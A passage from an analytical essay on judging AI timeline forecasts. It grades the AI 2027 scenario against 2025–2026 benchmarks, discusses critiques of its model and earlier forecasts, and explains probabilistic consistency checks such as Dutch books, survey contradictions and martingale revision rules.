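| SWE-bench Verified (software problems), from 72% | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | about 0.2 |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion | slightly above 1 |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 | 0.44 |
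| METR's time horizon at 80% success, against the original graph | | | 0.66 |
| The same, against the forecasting model | | | 1.04 |

The score on SWE-bench rose by 2.5 points, while the scenario predicted a rise of 13. Respondents to AI Digest's survey made a similar but smaller error in their forecasts for the end of the year. An independent check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), was much more favorable. It reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% on September 29, which made the prediction only weeks late. But the model got that score by making several attempts in parallel. One reader calculated that, even counting such scores, results on the benchmark had risen by two points a month, a third slower than the three points the scenario implied. Using only the growth since May, the same reader calculated a pace more than 60% slower than the scenario's.

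There was a similar argument over OSWorld, a test of computer use. The scenario predicted a score of 65% by August, and AI reached 62% in late September and 70% on October 3. Those scores were on a revised version of the test, though, and a reader put the best score on the original at about 56%.

The time horizon gives two estimates of pace because the project had published a graph that didn't match its own model. METR's measurements were slightly ahead of the model's central path, which reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, but well behind the curve on the graph. Adjusting the scenario's timeline by this measure alone would put full coding automation in December 2026 using the model's path, and nearly a year later, in November 2027, using the mistaken graph.

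The choice of average matters about as much. The project first averaged the predictions within each category, such as revenue or computing power, and then averaged the categories, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the method. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, where growth was mostly on schedule. If those seven had all had a pace of exactly 1, the other eight would have averaged only

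(15 × 0.75 − 7 × 1) / 8 ≈ 0.53

The project argues that computing power is less central to its uncertainty than what AI can do with it. That seems right, and the choice is unlikely to be self-serving, since it made the scenario look worse. But the stretched dates still depend on this choice, which moves them by many months.

| Pace | Full coding automation | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 58% (lowest category average) | April 2028 | December 2029 |
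| 65% (project's summary) | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% (mean of single predictions) | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% (median of single predictions) | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The method doesn't work for the scenario's estimates of how much AI speeds up research on AI software. The project put the pace on this measure at only 17%. But nobody can observe the speed-up directly, and after publishing the scenario, the forecasters decided that they had overestimated it from the start. Suppose, for example, that they had predicted a rise from 1.10 to 1.30 times the normal speed, and now think it really rose from 1.00 to 1.13. Measured from the old starting point, the speed-up has grown by 0.03 of the predicted 0.20, a pace of 15%. Measured from the new one, it has grown by 0.13 of the predicted 0.20, a pace of 65%. The 17% figure is therefore mostly the result of a mistaken estimate for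 early 2025, not slow growth since then.

The project also reviewed the scenario's text and judged most of it on schedule. AI agents for personal tasks appeared but had trouble attracting users, while coding agents did better. The clearest miss was the size of the leading company's advantage, which the authors had imagined as three to nine months and now put at zero to two. Some of the successes were easy to predict, such as companies training models to follow a written specification, which the authors admit was already happening when they published.

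### From behind schedule to five months ahead

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, again depending on the measures and the average. Some of the increase was real, because revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario and the valuation measure had gone from 44% in February to roughly on schedule a few months later. But the project had also dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025. Dropping expired predictions makes sense for estimating the current speed, but it means we can't read the rise from 65% as a measured acceleration.

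The August grading also found larger errors than the first one. The worst concerned public attention to AI, which hadn't increased in the survey the authors had chosen. They wonder whether they should have picked a different measure, since AI seems to them much more prominent than a year earlier. They may be right, but a forecaster who can replace a measure after seeing the result can make almost any prediction look correct. The scenario also has China's government merging the country's AI projects and racing for computing power in mid-2026, which hadn't happened as far as they could tell.

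Then, in November, Lifland and colleagues announced that AI's acceleration of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. They used METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and calculated that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

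A pace of 70–90% in mid-August puts events roughly two to five months behind the scenario, and they can't have moved from there to five months ahead by November on the same scale. The August figure averages many measures, while the November figure uses only one, which had been among the furthest behind schedule in both earlier gradings. The November figure is also very uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up as low as 1.3 times. If AI caused 80% of that, the speed-up from AI would be about 1.24 times, which could easily put events behind the scenario again.

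Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the same month. Using data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, Naam calculated that the scenario's time horizons at 80% success were 111 and 114 times as long as those on real work inside the two companies, a gap of almost seven doublings. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the scenario forecast METR's measure, which uses tidier tasks than real research. AI would presumably have done worse on messy work in April 2025 too, so a large gap doesn't by itself show slow progress. Naam's stronger evidence is that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario or METR's trend would suggest.

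Later gradings may be even harder. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. The scenario also has no single time horizon to compare with at the end of 2026. The version made with the April 2025 model has AI completing tasks that take people about three working weeks by then, at 80% success, while a version made with the project's newer model has it completing tasks that take about a year. METR had measured about three hours in May 2026, so reaching even three working weeks (120 hours) by the end of December would take more than five doublings, or one every six weeks.

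### Why a pace doesn't give a date

Stretching the path assumes that progress will stay slower than the scenario by the same proportion as in the first months. At 65% of the scenario's pace, events were about three months behind it at the end of 2025. Full coding automation would arrive around April 2027 if progress then matched the scenario's speed, or in December 2027 if it stayed at 65%, and the 2025 data fit both possibilities.

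The more serious difficulty is that the scenario has two very different parts. Until late 2026, AI improves at roughly the rate many people expected. After that, AIs take over AI research and progress explodes. A reader of *Checking in on AI-2027* pointed out that even a hardcore skeptic of the scenario would probably have made errors about mid-2025 no larger than the scenario's own. If so, the likelihood ratio between the scenario's authors and the skeptics is close to one for the first part, and a good grade there is little evidence for the second. The scenario's authors wrote in February that they would probably still be unsure at the end of 2026 whether the explosion would begin in 2027.

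Stretching a predicted path by a single number also moves every date in the same direction, so it can't show that steady progress at a moderate pace may make very early dates less likely but somewhat later dates more likely. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowers the chance of fully automated AI research before 2028 because progress in 2025 was not unusually fast. It also describes a reasonable case that the same observations should raise the chance of automation by 2033, because they make a fairly fast trend easier to trust, but concludes that the first effect is stronger.

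The same problem arises when progress is fast. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats METR's November findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an explosion will follow. So far, AI has sped up research without being badly held back by a shortage of computing power for experiments, which rules out the most pessimistic views about such bottlenecks. The bottlenecks could still take effect later, which Davidson thinks was always more plausible. Being five months ahead on automating research therefore doesn't imply that superintelligence will arrive five months early.

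### Should events have kept up with the scenario?

The scenario's team didn't expect events to keep up with it, so a pace of 65% doesn't necessarily mean the forecast failed. Alexander, who helped write the scenario, called it an "80th percentile fast scenario" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, meaning roughly that the team saw a one-in-five chance of things going at least that fast. One of the scenario's authors described it similarly in a comment on *My AI predictions for 2027*. The team kept the story in 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered that the single most likely year and moving it would have been annoying.

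Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians both implied slower progress than the scenario. In the scenario, AI passes the human level in mid-2027, 27 months after publication. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2028. Mid-2028 is 39 months after publication, so his median implies 27/39, or 69%, of the scenario's pace. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gives Lifland's median for a superhuman coder as 2030. The scenario's superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication, and mid-2030 is 63 months after, which implies 37% of the scenario's pace. By this reckoning, the 65% pace was close to what Kokotajlo's median implied and much faster than what Lifland's did.

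But this calculation assumes that the expected delay is spread evenly, which neither author said. Lifland could have expected 2025 to go as written and the delay to come later, when AI has to close the gaps between benchmarks and real work. In that case, 65% fell short of what he expected. To settle the question, the authors would have needed to publish a range for each measure, such as 10th, 50th and 90th percentile forecasts for the SWE-bench score in mid-2025. Anyone could then have scored those forecasts in the usual way, without needing to know whether the path was a mode or a median.

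A path made by choosing the most likely next step each time will also tend to be too fast, as readers of *Checking in on AI-2027* explained, because a step can take much longer than expected but can't take less than no time. Suppose a scenario has ten steps that must happen in turn, and each has a 50% chance of taking one month, a 30% chance of taking two and a 20% chance of taking four. The most likely duration of each step is one month, so the written path takes ten months. The average duration is 1.9 months, so the real path takes 19 months on average. Events would move at about 53% of the written pace even though the forecaster had every probability right. Lifland replied that the team had also aimed for a path that seemed plausible as a whole, rather than choosing the most likely event at every point, so the bias may be smaller in *AI 2027* than in this example.

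For these reasons, a pace below 1 doesn't count for or against the authors. Comparing events with an equally detailed but slower scenario would be more informative. One reader wished somebody would write one running through 2028.

### The curve behind the date

A forecast of the final date also needs a curve for future years. The AI Futures Project published a forecasting model alongside the scenario. The most detailed criticism of the model is *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by titotal (2025), a computational physicist, who called its structure "highly questionable and at times barely justified".

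The main target was how the model extends METR's time horizon. The authors gave roughly 40% of their probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second about 4.1, the third about 3.6, and so on. Adding up infinitely many such doublings gives a finite total:

4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

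After *t* months, the number of doublings is ln(1 − t/45) / ln 0.9, which becomes infinite at 45 months. The table compares this with a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, with both starting from 15 minutes.

| Months after start | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 hour | 1.1 hours |
| 18 | 4 hours | 7 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | about 9,900 hours |
| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

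The curve reaches infinity at the same moment whatever the starting point. Starting at 15 minutes, it reaches tasks of one working month after about 28 months. Starting at 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times lower, it would get there after about 45 months. The forecast therefore depends very little on how good AI is today and almost entirely on the assumed 10%, and the original model included no uncertainty about that number.

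The model also allowed for AI speeding up its own development. titotal ran this part backward and found it implied that progress was already about 66% faster than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had separately estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. With the speed-up included, the central version of the accelerating curve did not match METR's historical data.

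To show how little METR's measurements constrain forecasts, titotal drew six curves, each of which someone could defend as a fit by giving reasons to ignore certain points. Superhuman coders arrive in mid-2026 on one curve, between 2031 and 2035 on another (depending on the time horizon required), and never on a third.

Lifland, replying for Kokotajlo as well, accepted several of titotal's points. They agreed that their widely shared graph did not represent the model, dropped one of their arguments for the accelerating curve, and paid titotal a $500 bounty. But they rejected the main conclusion. They wrote that they would have liked more empirical support but couldn't get it while including every factor that mattered, and that they still considered theirs the least bad model available. They also defended acceleration at long time horizons, arguing that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year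 tasks probably takes fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. They said that even someone who ruled out this kind of acceleration but accepted the rest of the model should put the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 above 10%.

*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the substance of titotal's work but argues that in several places it demands too close a match with past data. That objection seems fair for a model meant to organize judgments, but it is less fair for a graph that readers took as the model's prediction, and titotal's complaint about the graph was correct. In July 2025, Lifland moved his own median later, partly because of corrections to the model.

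The later grading doesn't settle the argument. METR's measurements through 2025 ran at 1.04 times the pace of the model's central path, but nine months after the start, the accelerating and steady curves in the table are only about five minutes apart, far too small a gap to detect in those measurements. By 36 months the curves differ by a factor of more than 150. The early part of the model can therefore get a good grade even if titotal is right about the rest.

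### Three earlier forecasts

Kokotajlo's reputation rests largely on an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It predicted models that reason in written steps, the use of more computing power when answering questions, American controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million. Alexander lists three errors. The export controls came in late 2022 instead of mid-2024, AI matched strong human players at the strategy game Diplomacy in late 2022 instead of 2025, and the predicted rise in AI propaganda did not happen.

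By the pace method, the two events that came early happened at more than twice the scenario's pace. So some of Kokotajlo's dates in the 2021 scenario were too late, whereas most of the dates *AI 2027* gave for 2025 were too early. This is evidence against the idea that he consistently predicts events too early. The 2021 scenario's record is impressive, but Alexander summarized it while promoting the sequel, and he listed memorable successes rather than scoring every prediction. The scenario also mostly extended ordinary progress, so its success is better evidence for the first part of *AI 2027* than for the intelligence explosion.

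Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. It called AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible and supported this with forecasts of the inputs to AI. Two years later, computing power and algorithms had each grown at roughly the predicted rate of half an order of magnitude (about threefold) a year, and investment had exceeded the forecast. The clearest miss was the prediction that openly available models would fade, leaving the United States with a lasting lead. In mid-2026 the best Chinese open models were only about three to six months behind. Aschenbrenner could be read as predicting only that the very best models would stay private, which is still true, but that weaker claim doesn't support the essays' advice to lock down AI companies' secrets to keep rivals from catching up. These results don't test the prediction of AGI itself,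 since the inputs could keep growing on schedule without producing AGI by 2027.

Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model, from 2020, is easier to check piece by piece. It estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, using comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, and then asks when someone could afford that much. The amount available is a product:

effective computation = money spent × computation per dollar × efficiency of algorithms

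A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quoted Alexander's retrospective on Cotra's model. Cotra was close on spending and computation per dollar, and so in effect predicted the boom in data centers. But Cotra assumed algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, efficiency grows by a factor of 3.7 at 30% a year and 243 at 200%, so this one input made the total about 65 times too small.

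Alexander traces the error mainly to a single paper, which had measured progress on an image-recognition task that was already easy. Algorithms improve faster on hard tasks, where more of the simple improvements remain to be found. Cotra had said she was least sure of this input. Several smaller errors pushed in the same direction. An early critic, known as Nostalgebraist, had warned that the elaborate model might depend on one or two rough guesses. The critic's main example was the falling price of computation, which Cotra got about right. Algorithms were a secondary example.

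Cotra's model has an advantage over a scenario because anyone can correct the wrong growth rate and rerun the model. If the price of computation and the spending forecast stay the same, faster algorithms bring every date forward. But the comparison with biology, which determines the model's estimate of how much computation transformative AI needs, is still untested, and data about spending, prices or algorithms can't test it.

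## Tests of internal consistency

Checking a scenario against events takes months or years, but anyone can check a forecaster's answers against one another on the day they appear. A set of forecasts is coherent if its probabilities together satisfy the rules of probability. If they don't, at least one must be wrong, even if they all concern 2100. Three rules are enough to check most timeline forecasts.

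| Rule | In symbols | Forecasts that break it |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of arrival by a later date can't be lower | P(by 2050) ≥ P(by 2040) | 40% by 2040 but 35% by 2050 |
| An event can't be likelier than something it requires | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A requires B | 50% for automating all jobs by 2047 but 35% for automating surgery by 2047 |
| Conditional and unconditional answers must agree | P(A) = P(C) × P(A if C) + P(not C) × P(A if not C) | 60% by 2040 without a slowdown, 10% with one, an even chance of a slowdown, but 50% overall (it should be 35%) |

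The rules apply to answers that someone gives at the same time, so a forecaster who changes every answer next month doesn't break them.

People often overlook the third rule when they quote a date. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how likely it was that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it did. The median answers were 80% and 2050. Someone who gave both answers, with 2050 as the even-odds date, would be giving AGI a 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, chance of arriving by 2050. Their overall median would be later than 2050, because the conditional forecast has to reach 62.5% before the overall chance reaches 50%.

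### How a bettor could profit from a contradiction

Suppose a forecaster's median date is 2047 for the automation of all jobs and 2055 for the automation of surgery. Surgery is one of those jobs, so the dates are in the wrong order. The forecaster is giving all jobs a 50% chance of being automated by the end of 2047, but surgery a lower chance, say 35%.

A forecaster who believes these numbers should consider $50 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if full automation arrives by the end of 2047, and $35 a fair price for a similar ticket on surgery. A bettor can sell the forecaster the first ticket, buy the second from them, and be $15 ahead before either ticket is settled.

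| By the end of 2047, machines can do | Bettor pays out | Bettor collects | Bettor's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither surgery nor all jobs | $0 | $0 | $15 |
| Surgery but not all jobs | $0 | $100 | $115 |
| All jobs, including surgery | $100 | $100 | $15 |

Machines that can do all jobs can also do surgery, so the bettor gains at least $15 whatever happens, without needing to know anything about AI. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The guaranteed profit is a useful measure of how badly two answers conflict, even though few people would wait until 2047 for $15.

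### Asking for a year or for a probability

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 196 of the 2,778 participants gave at least one inconsistent set of probabilities, in which an event was less likely to have happened by a later date than by an earlier one. Grace and colleagues treated these answers as errors and removed them. Seven of the 196 gave probabilities that added up to 100%, which suggests that they had misunderstood the question. Someone who answers 50%, 30% and 20% for the next 10, 20 and 50 years may be dividing 100% among three separate periods. Their real forecast would then be 50%, 80% and 100%, which is coherent.

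A much larger inconsistency appears between respondents whom AI Impacts asked for a number of years and those it asked for probabilities. Their median answers in 2023 were as follows.

| Question about HLMI | Median answers |
|---|---|
| How many years until the chance is 10%, 50% and 90%? | 5, 20 and 50 years |
| What is the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years? | 10%, 30% and 50% |

The first group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, while the second gave it a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40. Taking medians can't produce this difference by itself, because if half of a group thinks HLMI is at least 50% likely within 20 years, the group's median probability for 20 years should also be 50%. In the fitted curves, too, the time until HLMI is 50% likely is twice as long for the second group as for the first.

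AI Impacts assigned the wording at random, so the groups should have held similar views. Grace explains in *FAQ* (2025) that the first surveys had shown that answers were sensitive to wording, so later surveys kept all the versions. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, asking for probabilities produced later dates for HLMI, typically by about 20 years.

The effect also appears in forecasts of more immediate, concrete events. When AI Impacts looked at forecasts for automating the job of retail salesperson, the median respondent asked about 2043 gave a 50% chance. Among respondents asked for the year when the chance would reach 50%, 2043 was at the 85th percentile of answers. Wording can matter far more when probabilities are tiny. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers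 asked. Those who saw examples of the odds of unlikely events gave much lower estimates.

A difference of 20 years is as large as many disagreements between forecasters. If one survey asks for a year and another asks for a probability, a 20-year gap between their dates may therefore come from the form of the question rather than from any difference in what the two groups believe.

### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

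The 69-year gap between HLMI and full automation of labor is a more serious problem because the dates are also in the wrong order. Grace originally intended "task" to be broad enough to include any occupation as one complicated task. On that reading, full automation should come no later than HLMI.

The combined answers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, but the chance of full automation didn't reach 20% until 2051. If one forecaster had given both answers, a bettor could have sold them a ticket paying $100 on HLMI by 2047 for $50, bought one from them on full automation by the same year for less than $20, and made a sure profit of more than $30.

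Each person answered only one of the two questions, so the survey doesn't show that any respondent held both views. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, and a similar gap appeared in all three surveys, so differences between the respondents are unlikely to explain the gap. Either the two groups understood the questions to be about different events, or their answers depended heavily on the wording.

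One difference between the questions is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume no major disruption to science. The third rule shows how much disruption the others would have had to expect. Suppose that HLMI and full automation are the same event, and that a disruption would prevent it completely. The chance of full automation by 2051 is then the chance of no disruption multiplied by the HLMI forecast, which is slightly above 50% by that date:

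20% ≈ P(no disruption) × 50%

P(no disruption) ≈ 40%

Respondents would have had to think there was about a 60% chance that a catastrophe would halt progress by 2051, and an even higher chance if automation could survive the disruption. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post by a former AI Impacts employee, argues that nuclear war, catastrophic climate change and pandemics much worse than COVID-19 aren't likely enough over that period to justify such an estimate. Its author also doubts that most respondents read the instructions so closely.

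Alternatively, respondents may have read only the jobs question as a question about adoption. They would then have to expect people to keep their jobs for more than half a century after machines could do all of them better and more cheaply. Or they may have taken "tasks" to mean only mental work, in which case they expect robots to need another fifty years or more, even with help from very capable AI, to match human hands. Both views are possible, but each is a strong claim, and nothing in the answers shows that many respondents held either.

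The best guess in the post is that people imagine a task as something narrow and well specified, whereas a job also includes vague responsibilities. The preceding questions may have encouraged this view. Respondents asked about HLMI had first considered four tasks from a list of 39, such as folding laundry. Those asked about full automation had first considered four jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Respondents expected surgeon and AI researcher to take longer to automate than any task on the list. Each group may have taken "all" to mean all tasks or jobs like the ones it had just considered.

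The post suggests testing this explanation with existing data. Because respondents received different tasks at random, researchers can check whether those who received easier ones gave earlier dates for HLMI. A future survey could also ask some people both the question about tasks and the one about jobs. If the same person still gave a date for jobs decades later than for tasks, we would know that they saw a real difference and could ask what it was.

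A third estimate from Grace and colleagues supports the earlier date. They asked researchers how much of the progress toward human-level performance in their own area had happened since they started working in it. Extending that rate without acceleration gave a median of 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for full automation. This isn't decisive, because HLMI can't arrive until the slowest area reaches human level, while the median describes a typical area.

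The answers do seem to pass one conditional check. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the median respondent gave a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within thirty years of HLMI. Combined with a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, this implies at least a 30% chance of full automation by 2077. A straight line between the published forecasts for full automation, 20% by 2051 and 50% by 2116, gives 32%. But the check sets only a minimum, and it assumes that the 60% applies equally whether HLMI arrives early or late.

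The survey contains a smaller contradiction of the same kind. Respondents put HLMI 24 years away, but solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, 27 years away. If HLMI covers every task, it can't arrive before machines can do this one. The post mentions two possible explanations. Most people who answered the HLMI question had not been asked about the mathematical task, and nobody knows whether human workers can solve such problems. If they can't, machines might outperform humans at every task that humans can do and still fail at this one.

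### Turning conflicting answers into one date

In 2024, Tom Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 answers for AI Impacts and proposed a single date, 2073, for the automation of all tasks or occupations. That date falls between the two published dates but is not close to either.

| Answers included | Method of combining them | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
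| Full automation of labor | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, with equal weight | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's recalculation puts full automation at 2110 instead of the published 2116. The year 2843 depends more on the fitted curves than on anyone's opinion. Respondents asked for probabilities gave them only for the next 50 years, and their median chance of full automation within that period was 10%. The curves must also eventually reach 100%, so they can't represent someone who thinks full automation may never happen.

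Taking the median of the curves instead of the mean makes a large difference because respondents disagreed so much. Suppose five people give full automation by 2060 chances of 0%, 0%, 5%, 60% and 95%. The mean is 32%, but the median is 5%. For later dates the median is higher than the mean, because most people are nearly certain that full automation will have happened by then and a few doubters pull the mean down. That is why the 20% and 80% dates are much closer together in the last row than in the other two.

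Some statisticians recommend averaging odds by their geometric mean, which gives more weight to extreme forecasts. For forecasts of 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives about 3.2%. If the first forecast is 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean barely changes, but the geometric mean of odds gives about 1%. Adamczewski couldn't use this method because many respondents gave chances of exactly 0% or 100%, and a single 0% makes the combined forecast 0%.

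Adamczewski had very low confidence that the median was better than the mean. More than twice as many people had answered the question about tasks as the one about occupations, so Adamczewski chose to resample the answers about occupations to give the two questions equal weight. Weighting every respondent equally would presumably have produced an earlier date.

The main argument for merging the two answers is that readers otherwise see only one of them. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the survey, and seven reported at least one of the two dates. Six of those gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. Readers who are told that researchers expect human-level AI by 2047 usually don't learn that researchers gave a date in the next century when asked a slightly different question.

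A compromise date of 2073 doesn't resolve the contradiction. It is 26 years too late if the question about tasks captured what researchers believe, and 43 years too early if the question about occupations did. Adamczewski advises against publishing a single year, and would also show how much respondents disagreed. The middle half of the merged forecasts for 2048 ranged from a 1% to a 60% chance.

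### Automated checks on AI forecasters

Surveys contain only a few pairs of questions whose answers have to agree, but a computer can generate thousands. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built a system that uses a language model to turn a forecasting question into logically related ones, such as its opposite. The system then puts each question separately to the AI forecaster being tested and measures how far the answers depart from ten consistency rules.

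Their main measure is the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecaster, much as in the surgery example, but with payoffs based on the log score. If a forecaster gives an event probability *p* and its opposite probability *q*, then

inconsistency = −2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)]

This measure is zero when the probabilities given to an event and its opposite add up to 100%. For 50% and 60% it is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing a check. For 89% and 1% it is about 0.06. Both pairs miss 100% by ten points, but the second is worse because the forecaster gives the opposite event a 1% chance, while the 89% forecast implies 11%, an elevenfold difference.

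AI forecasters in 2024 often failed consistency checks. OpenAI's o1-mini, then among the best reasoning models, failed the check on opposites for 58% of questions from forecasting websites and 52% of questions based on news articles. The researchers also measured the correlation between forecasters' inconsistency and their Brier scores. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

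| Check | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "A or B" is at least as likely as either, and no likelier than their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Consistency on conditional questions was a good guide to accuracy. Some simpler checks were useless or even misleading, perhaps partly because they are easy to pass. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks, but fails both conditional checks in the table because 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%.

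The correlations are less impressive than they first look. The researchers tested only eight language models, with a few variations in prompting, and left out any forecaster that did worse than always saying 50%. Better models tend to be better at most things, so even a test unrelated to forecasting can correlate with forecasting accuracy. Errors on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, only a little below those for the ten checks combined. The questions also resolved within a few months, so the results don't show whether consistency is correlated with accuracy about events decades away.

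Paleka and colleagues then tried to improve a forecaster by making it more consistent. Their program asked it related questions and adjusted the answers until a bettor could no longer profit. The forecaster became more consistent on the rules the program enforced, but didn't reliably improve on other rules or become more accurate.

The surgery example shows why such a correction may help little. The simplest way to reconcile 50% for full automation with 35% for surgery is to change both to 42.5%. This reduces the combined squared error in all three possible outcomes, but if both events happen, the error falls only from 0.673 to 0.661, because the surgery forecast improves while the full automation forecast gets worse. Giving both events a 90% chance would have produced a combined error of 0.02.

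The researchers also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which will allow a test over a few years. The method is harder to apply to people, because a person who sees two related questions together can adjust the answers to match, while a language model can answer each question with no memory of the others. People's consistency is therefore more informative when the questions are asked weeks apart or the connection between them is hidden.

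### What a contradiction proves

When two forecasts contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. The 2023 respondents forecast HLMI for 2047 and the solution of a famous mathematical problem three years later. AI solved one in 2026, so the mathematics forecast was far too late, but the HLMI forecast may also be wrong. Nobody could have worked out from the contradiction alone that the mathematics forecast was the larger error.

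Coherence is easy to achieve. A forecaster in 2026 could multiply every waiting time by ten, turning 2036 into 2126, and the forecasts would still be consistent with each other. Anyone who takes all their probabilities from one mathematical model also gets coherent forecasts, however bad the model's assumptions are. Each of titotal's six different curves through METR's data could produce a coherent set of dates.

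Failing an easy check should therefore change our trust more than passing it. Suppose 90% of good forecasters and 60% of poor ones would pass, and we think a forecaster is equally likely to be good or poor. A pass raises the chance that the forecaster is good from 50% to 60%, and a failure lowers it to 20%. These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for timeline forecasters. The size of the failure matters too, because a one-point discrepancy may be due to rounding.

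A contradiction in a group's median forecasts is weaker evidence against its members than a contradiction in one member's forecasts, because medians can conflict even when each member's forecasts are consistent. This could happen if, for example, three people answered the Forecasting Research Institute's questions about AGI.

| Forecaster | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Chance by 2050 |
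|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Second | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Third | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Median | 60% | 60% | 27% |

Each person's third number is the product of their first two, but the medians of the first two multiply to 36%, while the median of the third is 27%. For the same reason, the 40% chance of AGI by 2050 calculated from the panel's two medians may differ from the median expert's own estimate.

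This defense doesn't work for the gap between HLMI and full automation. If every member of a group thinks one event is at least as likely as another, the group's median and mean will preserve that order. So if all the researchers believed that full automation comes no later than HLMI, and answered accordingly, combining their answers could not have put full automation 69 years after HLMI.

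## What revisions over time reveal about a forecaster

Consistency checks compare answers given at the same time, but probability theory also limits how forecasts can change as evidence comes in. Forecasters who expect next month's evidence to raise their estimate, on average, should raise it now. Readers can use this rule to check forecasters who keep revising their dates, as many did in 2025 and 2026.

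### Why a rational forecast has no predictable drift

Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2040 and is waiting for some test results. Good results have a 40% chance and would raise the estimate to 45%. Bad results must then lower it to 20%:

0.4 × 45% + 0.6 × 20% = 30%

If bad results would leave the estimate at 30%, the expected estimate after the test would be 36%, so the forecaster should already be saying 36%. A rational forecaster's probabilities for a fixed event form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value equals its present value.

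The rule applies to the average change, so a forecaster may still know which direction is more likely. Most months will be quiet, and each quiet month slightly lowers the chance of arrival by 2040, but the small chance of a jump to 100% balances these falls. The rule also requires the event to stay the same. The probability of arrival "within ten years" can drift for good reasons, because the phrase refers to a different period each time someone asks, unlike "by the end of 2040".

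One check is that a well-calibrated forecaster who starts many questions at 10% should later reach 50% on at most a fifth of them. Suppose the forecaster reaches 50% on a share *s* of the questions. Half of those events will happen, which makes up *s*/2 of all the events. Only 10% of all the events happen, so *s*/2 can't exceed 10%, and *s* can't exceed 20%.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, developed a second check, which compares how much people change their minds with how much more certain they become. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. When a forecast moves from *p* to *q*, a little algebra gives

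(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The left side is the squared change minus the fall in uncertainty. The right side has an expected value of zero, because the forecaster already knows *p* and the martingale rule makes the expected value of *p* − *q* zero. The expected squared change therefore equals the expected fall in uncertainty, and the same is true of the totals over any number of revisions.

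### Why one path proves little

Consider a forecaster who moves from 10% to 20%, then 35%, then 50%. The squared changes add up to

0.10² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.055

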